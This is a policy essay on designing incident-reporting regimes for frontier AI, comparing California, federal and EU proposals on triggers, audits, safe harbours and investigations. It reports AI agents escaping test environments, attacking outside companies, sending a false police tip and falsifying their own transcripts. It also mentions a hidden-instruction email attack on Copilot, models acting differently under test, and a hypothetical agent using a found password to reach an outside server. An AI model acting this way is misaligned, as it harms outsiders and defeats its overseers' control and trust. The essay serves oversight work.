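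Federal efforts are less advanced. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The White House called disclosure a duty, but its announcement specified no sanctions or way to check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the broader FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* dates the latter to 23 July. In mid-November CalMatters still described a lack of federal AI rules.

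Research groups have made more detailed proposals, none of which has legal force. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) responded to the governor's order with *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on the day of the order. The brief makes seven recommendations for US states and the EU.

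### Triggers that don't depend on harm

Most of California's current definition applies only after harm has occurred, and the rest requires the developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased. LawAI would replace that judgement with events a developer can observe. A developer would have to report each of these whether or not it hurt anyone:

- someone accesses, changes or copies the weights of an unreleased model without authorisation;
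- a model gets around its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own;
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

This list would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and almost certainly the Australian one, without any argument about catastrophic risk. The overlap between triggers also helps. For example, Anthropic's models reached real companies because a configuration error had left their test environments connected to the internet. A lawyer could argue that there was no control for the models to get around, but the cyberattack trigger would still apply.

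Companies exploit gaps in such definitions. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a study in which consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. LawAI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services add new categories by regulation, so that gaps could be closed without a new law.

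The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Congressman Nathaniel Moran, mixes events with capabilities. Developers would have seven days to report a model's attempt to evade human oversight, even a failed one, according to the Gladewater Mirror. They would also have to report capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But a capability is a hazard that later versions of the model will probably share. It fits better in a regular risk report, such as the quarterly one LawAI wants from large developers, than in a channel for events that may need a response within days.

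### Models in training, testing and internal use

Most of the 2026 incidents involved models that their developers were training or testing. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and LawAI notes that public data don't show whether the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion passed that threshold. As training methods improve, smaller models will also become as capable as today's largest. LawAI would therefore require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes), whether released, internal or still in training. GovAI also wants reporting to cover training, evaluation and internal use.

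OpenAI supports part of this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that California require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" might cover near misses. But developers could do the monitoring described in the passage without reporting anything to the state, and a false tip to the police would fall outside its scope.

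A reporting duty on a few large developers can't cover models that anyone can download, because the developer can't see what other people's copies do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reporting rules to account for an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and to extend to the firms that deploy it.

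That would bring in many small firms, and in Michigan small firms were the worst at reporting amputations. CSET proposes combining mandatory reports from the companies a law covers with voluntary reports from others and a simple channel for the public. This seems a better start, because the few largest developers are easier to supervise, and the voluntary and public reports can show which other firms should be required to report next.

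### Finding incidents and keeping the evidence

Most of the delay in the Australian case came before OpenAI had found the breach. LawAI would require developers to maintain "reasonable" detection procedures, so that they can't avoid the duty to report by not looking. A legislature could strengthen this by starting the reporting deadline at the first automated alert, much as an unverified news story can start it for US carmakers. Without the detection requirement, that rule would give developers a reason to switch alerts off.

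Automated alerts also miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Outsiders can report an incident only if they know whom to tell, and RubyGems didn't know whose agents were flooding it. GovAI recommends attributing agents more reliably. For example, a developer's network could add an identifier to every web request its agents make. If an agent escaped through an unmonitored connection, its requests would carry no identifier, so this would work best for agents that cause trouble through their normal internet access.

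Developers also need to keep records. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately document less if they fear the records will end up in court. LawAI would make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years, and GovAI wants the rules to specify which data they must keep. A rule that applies only to known incidents would come too late in some cases. Anthropic found the false police tip 72 days after its model had sent it, and only because it had kept transcripts that nobody had yet connected to an incident. Developers would therefore have to keep all test transcripts for some minimum period.

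Transcripts aren't enough to explain an incident. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also keeping records of changes to an agent's permissions, and organisational records such as who approved what. At OpenAI, the transcripts could show how the agents reached the internet, but not why staff let the test continue after the June alert. Investigators also need whatever the agent read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which testers hid instructions in an email and extracted sensitive data. Without the email, the log would show an agent leaking data for no apparent reason.

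Unlike aircraft, AI agents can tamper with the records of what they did. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified their own transcripts. Developers therefore have to store the records where agents can't change them. Keeping more records also raises privacy concerns when they contain users' conversations, though less so in training and testing, where there are usually no customers.

### Auditing a few companies with complete records

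AI developers hold nearly all the evidence, so they can easily hide an incident. But there are only a few developers, and auditors can search their transcripts with software. By contrast, an auditor checking thousands of hospitals has to pay clinicians to read charts, and a near miss may not appear in the charts at all.

Reading a random sample of transcripts would rarely turn up an incident. If one run in a million contains an incident, a sample of 10,000 runs has only a 1% chance of including one. Auditors could instead plant 100 realistic records of incidents among the real ones and see how many the developer's search finds. If it finds 80, its true detection rate for incidents of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The test wouldn't measure how well the search finds new kinds of incident, which the auditors wouldn't have thought to plant. Hospitals and shipping authorities can't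 easily run such a test, because they would have to stage injuries or accidents.

The auditors also have to be independent. California's report recommends that the state license them and consider assigning them to companies, so that companies don't choose their own. A staff member of METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, was quoted by CalMatters as saying that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Under the proposal, auditors would have to give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

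### Near misses without a flood of reports

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. GovAI and LawAI would both make reporting them mandatory. LawAI would also require developers to report any other incident they think bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Herbosch would have the EU require a report when a near miss indicates a material increase in a model's systemic risk. Wei and Heim observe that near-miss systems are usually voluntary and that researchers agree such reports should not lead to punishment.

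Herbosch's condition would limit the number of reports but would also require the kind of judgement that made California's law hard to apply. LawAI's catch-all avoids legal uncertainty because it depends on the developer's own opinion, but that would also make it hard to enforce against a developer that never considers anything material.

Counting the safeguards an agent has passed would be more objective. Suppose a test environment has three independent barriers, and agents that try to leave get past each one 1% of the time. Out of 10 million attempts, 100,000 would pass the first barrier, 1,000 would pass the first two and 10 would escape. Requiring a report for every blocked attempt would give the recipient too many to review, while requiring one only after an agent had passed two barriers would produce about 1,000 near-miss reports. Developers could summarize most of these monthly and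 describe only the unusual ones in full.

In practice, barriers aren't always independent, and one wrong setting, like the configuration error at Anthropic, can disable all three. A near-miss rule should therefore also cover the discovery that a barrier wasn't working, even if no agent had yet exploited it.

### What a safe harbour would protect

GovAI recommends pilot schemes that offer developers a safe harbour in return for early, candid reports. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch suggests that regulators could go further and protect reporters from sanctions, as aviation does, or at least treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent, the White House task force has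 urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

A pilot's main risk is losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. An AI developer risks lawsuits, lost customers and action by several governments, so no single authority can offer it the same protection. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that the state released its recommendations. A federal promise of leniency wouldn't necessarily stop such a case.

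The safe harbour would have to cover more than the penalty for hiding an incident. Suppose a developer expects an incident to cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost contracts if anyone finds out, plus California's maximum penalty of $1 million if it hid the incident. Reporting costs $20 million for certain, while the expected cost of silence is $21 million multiplied by the chance of discovery. If only money matters, the developer reports when that chance is above 95% (20/21). Waiving the $1 million for companies that report would change nothing, because they don't owe it anyway.

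If a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, the developer would report when the chance of discovery was above 24% (5/21). Raising the penalty for silence to $60 million would put the threshold at 25% (20/80) without taking anything away from victims. Better audits would help in either case by raising the chance of discovery.

Immunity is also harder to justify morally for AI companies than for pilots. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake may die in the crash, but an agent's break-in mostly harms people outside the company that was testing it. Generous immunity could let a developer run risky tests and file a report whenever one went wrong. ASRS gives no immunity for accidents or crimes, and an AI scheme could copy that limit. It could fully protect reports of near misses but let outsiders who are harmed sue using the original records. A developer that leaves the worst part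 of an event out of its report, as Cruise did, should lose the protection.

Protecting the company does little for the engineer who has to speak up first. Wei and Heim point out that unions help to run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes, and that AI developers' staff have almost none. California's report would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. A safe harbour could go further by applying only to companies that agree not to punish staff for reporting honest mistakes. The freight and passenger railways in C3RS accepted a similar condition.

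### Who should receive the reports

NASA's role in ASRS is the usual model for a neutral recipient of reports, but Wei and Heim doubt that it suits AI. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Only 23 of 800 US railway companies took part in C3RS, which copied the NASA model. There are so few frontier developers that a voluntary scheme would suffer badly if even one stayed out. Removing names from reports would also protect developers less than it protects pilots, because rivals could often guess which company an incident came from.

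Neutrality may be hard to achieve in the White House process. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic from part of its supply chain, and Anthropic is fighting that decision in court. A company in that position may hesitate to send candid reports through a process designed by a Pentagon official. At the state level, LawAI would have the Office of Emergency Services both receive and investigate reports.

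Experts also move between the companies and the state. Among the contributors listed in Ziosi's *Trust but Verify*, one now works at the Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. A neutral body would have to recruit from the same small group, though this doesn't show that any of the three is biased.

It would make sense to split reports between two recipients. Listed events should go to an authority that can act quickly and order a developer to stop a test. A separate body with no power to punish should receive near misses, because it needs candid reports and time to compare cases.

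Developers may also have to report the same event to several governments:

| Rule or proposal | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| California's November recommendations | 48 hours | State government | Not binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | State government | Takes effect in January 2027 |
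| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | US Department of Commerce | Introduced in Congress |
| White House process | Immediately | Federal officials | No sanctions specified |
| EU Code of Practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | AI Office | Voluntary |

Wei and Heim count at least 45 US federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, from 22 agencies, and some are duplicates. They also describe a simpler arrangement, the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of events such as chemical spills and passes them to the right agency. A shared form for AI incidents could work in the same way, with a short initial notice and details added later. The AI Incident Reporting Act also provides for initial reports followed by supplements.

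### Independent investigation

METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face intrusion only because OpenAI let them, and only within limits it had agreed to. CSET proposes an independent agency that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend changes. GovAI wants independent investigations of near misses as well, if they are serious enough. LawAI proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings.

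CSET's design is the closest to the NTSB. Wei and Heim note that the NTSB lets outside parties take part, which gives them a reason to cooperate because they gain access to information about the accident. California's November report is narrower. It would require an investigation after each emergency shutdown order, so an intrusion that ended before the state stepped in might not be investigated.

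AI investigators can give the same model the same task many times in a secure copy of the environment, whereas the NTSB and the nuclear regulator can't repeat a plane crash or a storm at a power plant. If the model escaped in 5 of 1,000 repeats, the estimated chance of escape under those conditions would be about 0.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%.

This works only if the developer has kept the transcripts and the exact versions of the model and its environment. The model might also behave differently if it detected that the repeat was a test. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. A low escape rate in the repeats would therefore be weaker evidence than a high one.

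Investigations also have to lead to fixes. GovAI recommends that developers write plans to fix the failures found, and that someone check that the fixes are made. Hospitals and the FAA both had reports that could have prompted changes but didn't, so this step matters as much as the power to investigate.

### Warning rival developers

A weakness in one developer's test environment may also exist in other developers'. LawAI says the Office of Emergency Services can currently share reports with parts of the state and federal governments but not with rival developers, and proposes letting it send those developers confidential alerts. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also stresses getting useful information to the right people in time. Direct exchange between companies could be faster,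 but they would have to be willing to tell competitors about their failures.

The main objections to sharing alerts with other developers concern trade secrets, dangerous details and competition law. An alert can usually avoid trade secrets, because other developers need to know which weakness to look for, not how the affected company trained its model. Dangerous details are harder to handle, since the steps an agent took to break in could help a human attacker. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes giving such details only to people who need them to assess or fix the problem. Any secrecy would have to be justified by a specific risk and reviewed later, so that companies couldn't use security as a permanent excuse.

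Wei and Heim write that policymakers need to settle, among other questions, how antitrust law affects the sharing of safety information. Rival companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or release dates. Sending alerts through a public body would remove much of the need for such meetings, and the rules could limit the alerts to technical failures and fixes.

Some warnings will come without a fix. Companies can often patch a security flaw, but Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. If models tend to look for test answers online, developers who receive an alert may only be able to watch for the behavior and block the connections it depends on.

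### A near miss from detection to published lesson

Suppose a country adopts the two-recipient design. Developers must tell a safety authority about listed events within 48 hours of discovering them. They report near misses to a neutral body, and courts and regulators can't use those reports as evidence.

During training, an agent is asked to speed up a data-processing job. It finds a password left in a settings file and uses it to request a server outside its test environment. The cloud provider refuses because the account has reached its spending limit. No outsider is harmed.

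A recorder that the agent can't alter stores the request, and a monitor alerts the engineer on call. None of the barriers meant to contain the agent had stopped it. A spending limit that the company had set to control costs did, and the engineer could easily conclude from this that the system had worked. The engineer sends the neutral body a half-page report the next day.

The developer then searches 40,000 earlier training runs and finds three more attempts to use the password. Two failed, but in the third, five weeks earlier, the account still had money in it, and the agent ran a server on the open internet for six minutes. This is a listed event because a model got around its developer's controls. The developer notifies the authority within 48 hours of finding it, and the authority orders the developer to pause similar training runs until it has removed the password. The near-miss report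 stays protected, but anyone harmed by the server can still sue using the original records.

Analysts at the neutral body ask for the agent's transcripts and the settings file. They learn that the password came with a template from a public software project, and that other developers may also use the template. Six days after the first alert, the body tells those developers to check the template for stored passwords. It leaves the company's name and the agent's exact steps out of the warning. Two of the developers find the same password in their own systems and remove it.

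A month later, the developer says it has removed all stored passwords and blocked outside connections. An auditor checks by planting a fake password that gives no access and logging every attempt to use it. Agents try it in 12 of the next 10,000 runs. The developer's monitors catch 11 of the attempts, and the developer fixes the gap that caused them to miss the other. After three months, the neutral body publishes a short account without names, warning that agents may use any password they find and that a spending limit is not a security barrier.

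The neutral body would not have learned of the near miss if the monitor had failed to catch the original request. Suppose monitors catch 80% of such events, staff judge 90% of the caught events reportable, and they report 90% of those. The system then captures 65% of events (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). If staff reported every event they judged reportable, the capture rate would rise to 72%. If monitors instead caught 95% of events, it would rise to 77%.
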